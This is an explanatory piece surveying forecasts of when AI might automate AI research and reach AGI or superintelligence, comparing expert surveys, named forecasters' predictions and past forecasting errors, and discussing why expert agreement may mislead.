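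The experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. The median expert also expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century".

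LEAP also shows how easily people can misread a forecast. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate would give the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

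### When AI might do AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally carries out whole projects. They disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

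Much depends on how similar programming is to research. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". METR's later results on tasks that need judgement suggest a wider gap between the two.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. By this he means an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He argues that AI mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, and that models can already do much of this engineering. He thinks they can't yet invent radically new ideas, but may not need to. No AI system had produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's "move 37", which he counted as weak evidence against his forecast. The mathematical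 proofs of autumn 2026 have since weakened that doubt, at least for mathematics.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a more precise milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this before 2029, the most aggressive forecast in the group. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

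The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The model may have been wrong, but the new estimate may also be too high, since the low end of METR's own range for the total speed-up was 1.3 times. The group also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these left out further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But they also relied partly on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

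The group's forecasts involve a lot of judgement as well as modelling. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

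### When AGI and superintelligence might arrive

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. A typical person could not do that, so his standard is much higher than the one Genewein and colleagues use.

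Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg forecasts something closer to their standard. According to Digg, on 25 November he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By this he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Both founders could be right, since Legg's easier milestone could arrive in 2027 and Hassabis's harder one in 2028 or 2029.

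The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than either. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their highest figure matches Legg's estimate for a much easier milestone. Such a system would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though it might not outperform a whole research field.

Few people give dates for superintelligence itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. That forecast and the AI Futures Project's depend on both when automation arrives and what happens afterwards. Someone could agree with Clark about 2028 and still expect superintelligence decades later, if additional research turns out to bring little improvement.

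### How past forecasts turned out

Early predictions of human-level AI were far too optimistic. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it can't show how often forecasters were right. But all three men were distinguished scientists, and they were still wrong by decades.

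Since late 2024, most errors have gone the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results, including his own from the LEAP panel:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
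| When a model reaches a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Best score on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | $90 billion by December (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a good rule would have been to expect whatever these leaders predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

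Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks almost flat may soon rise steeply.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Their largest errors were on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results, so it would be a mistake to move every forecast of AGI earlier by the same proportion.

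In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how automated research might lead to superintelligence during 2027. They chose that year because it seemed the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In the project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. That is a good result for such a detailed forecast, but nobody can yet grade the later part, in which automated research takes AI from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

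### Why agreement among experts may mislead

Some of the samples consist largely of people who already took the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found some of their participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that is weak evidence of how common the view is among researchers in general. The large surveys are more representative. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Even so, surveys of AI researchers tend to miss people who expect little from AI, because they are less likely to make a career of it.

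Clark, Hassabis and Legg helped found companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. *The Economist*, cited by Wladawsky-Berger, suspects that marketing may be part of the motive for their boldest predictions. But company insiders see unreleased models, and their recent forecasts have been among the more accurate. Marketing also doesn't easily explain *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling its pace. The statement gives no dates, however, and doesn't show how many employees disagreed with it.

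Forecasters also share most of their information. Mowshowitz describes many of them revising their dates after reading the same METR assessment. If METR's estimate is too high, they will all be wrong in the same direction, so ten such revisions provide little more evidence than one. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that all five expert groups it reviewed had shortened their forecasts in recent years, and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the groups had reacted too slowly to earlier evidence, since a forecaster who uses new evidence well should move their dates later about as often as earlier.

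The hardest problem is the lack of feedback. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts, but AGI and superintelligence have not yet arrived, so nobody can check which methods predict them best. LEAP partly makes up for this with short-term questions, and in 2026 it began asking panellists to update their earlier answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. But superforecasters, who had the best records on world events, underestimated AI more than the experts did, and skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to superintelligence either.
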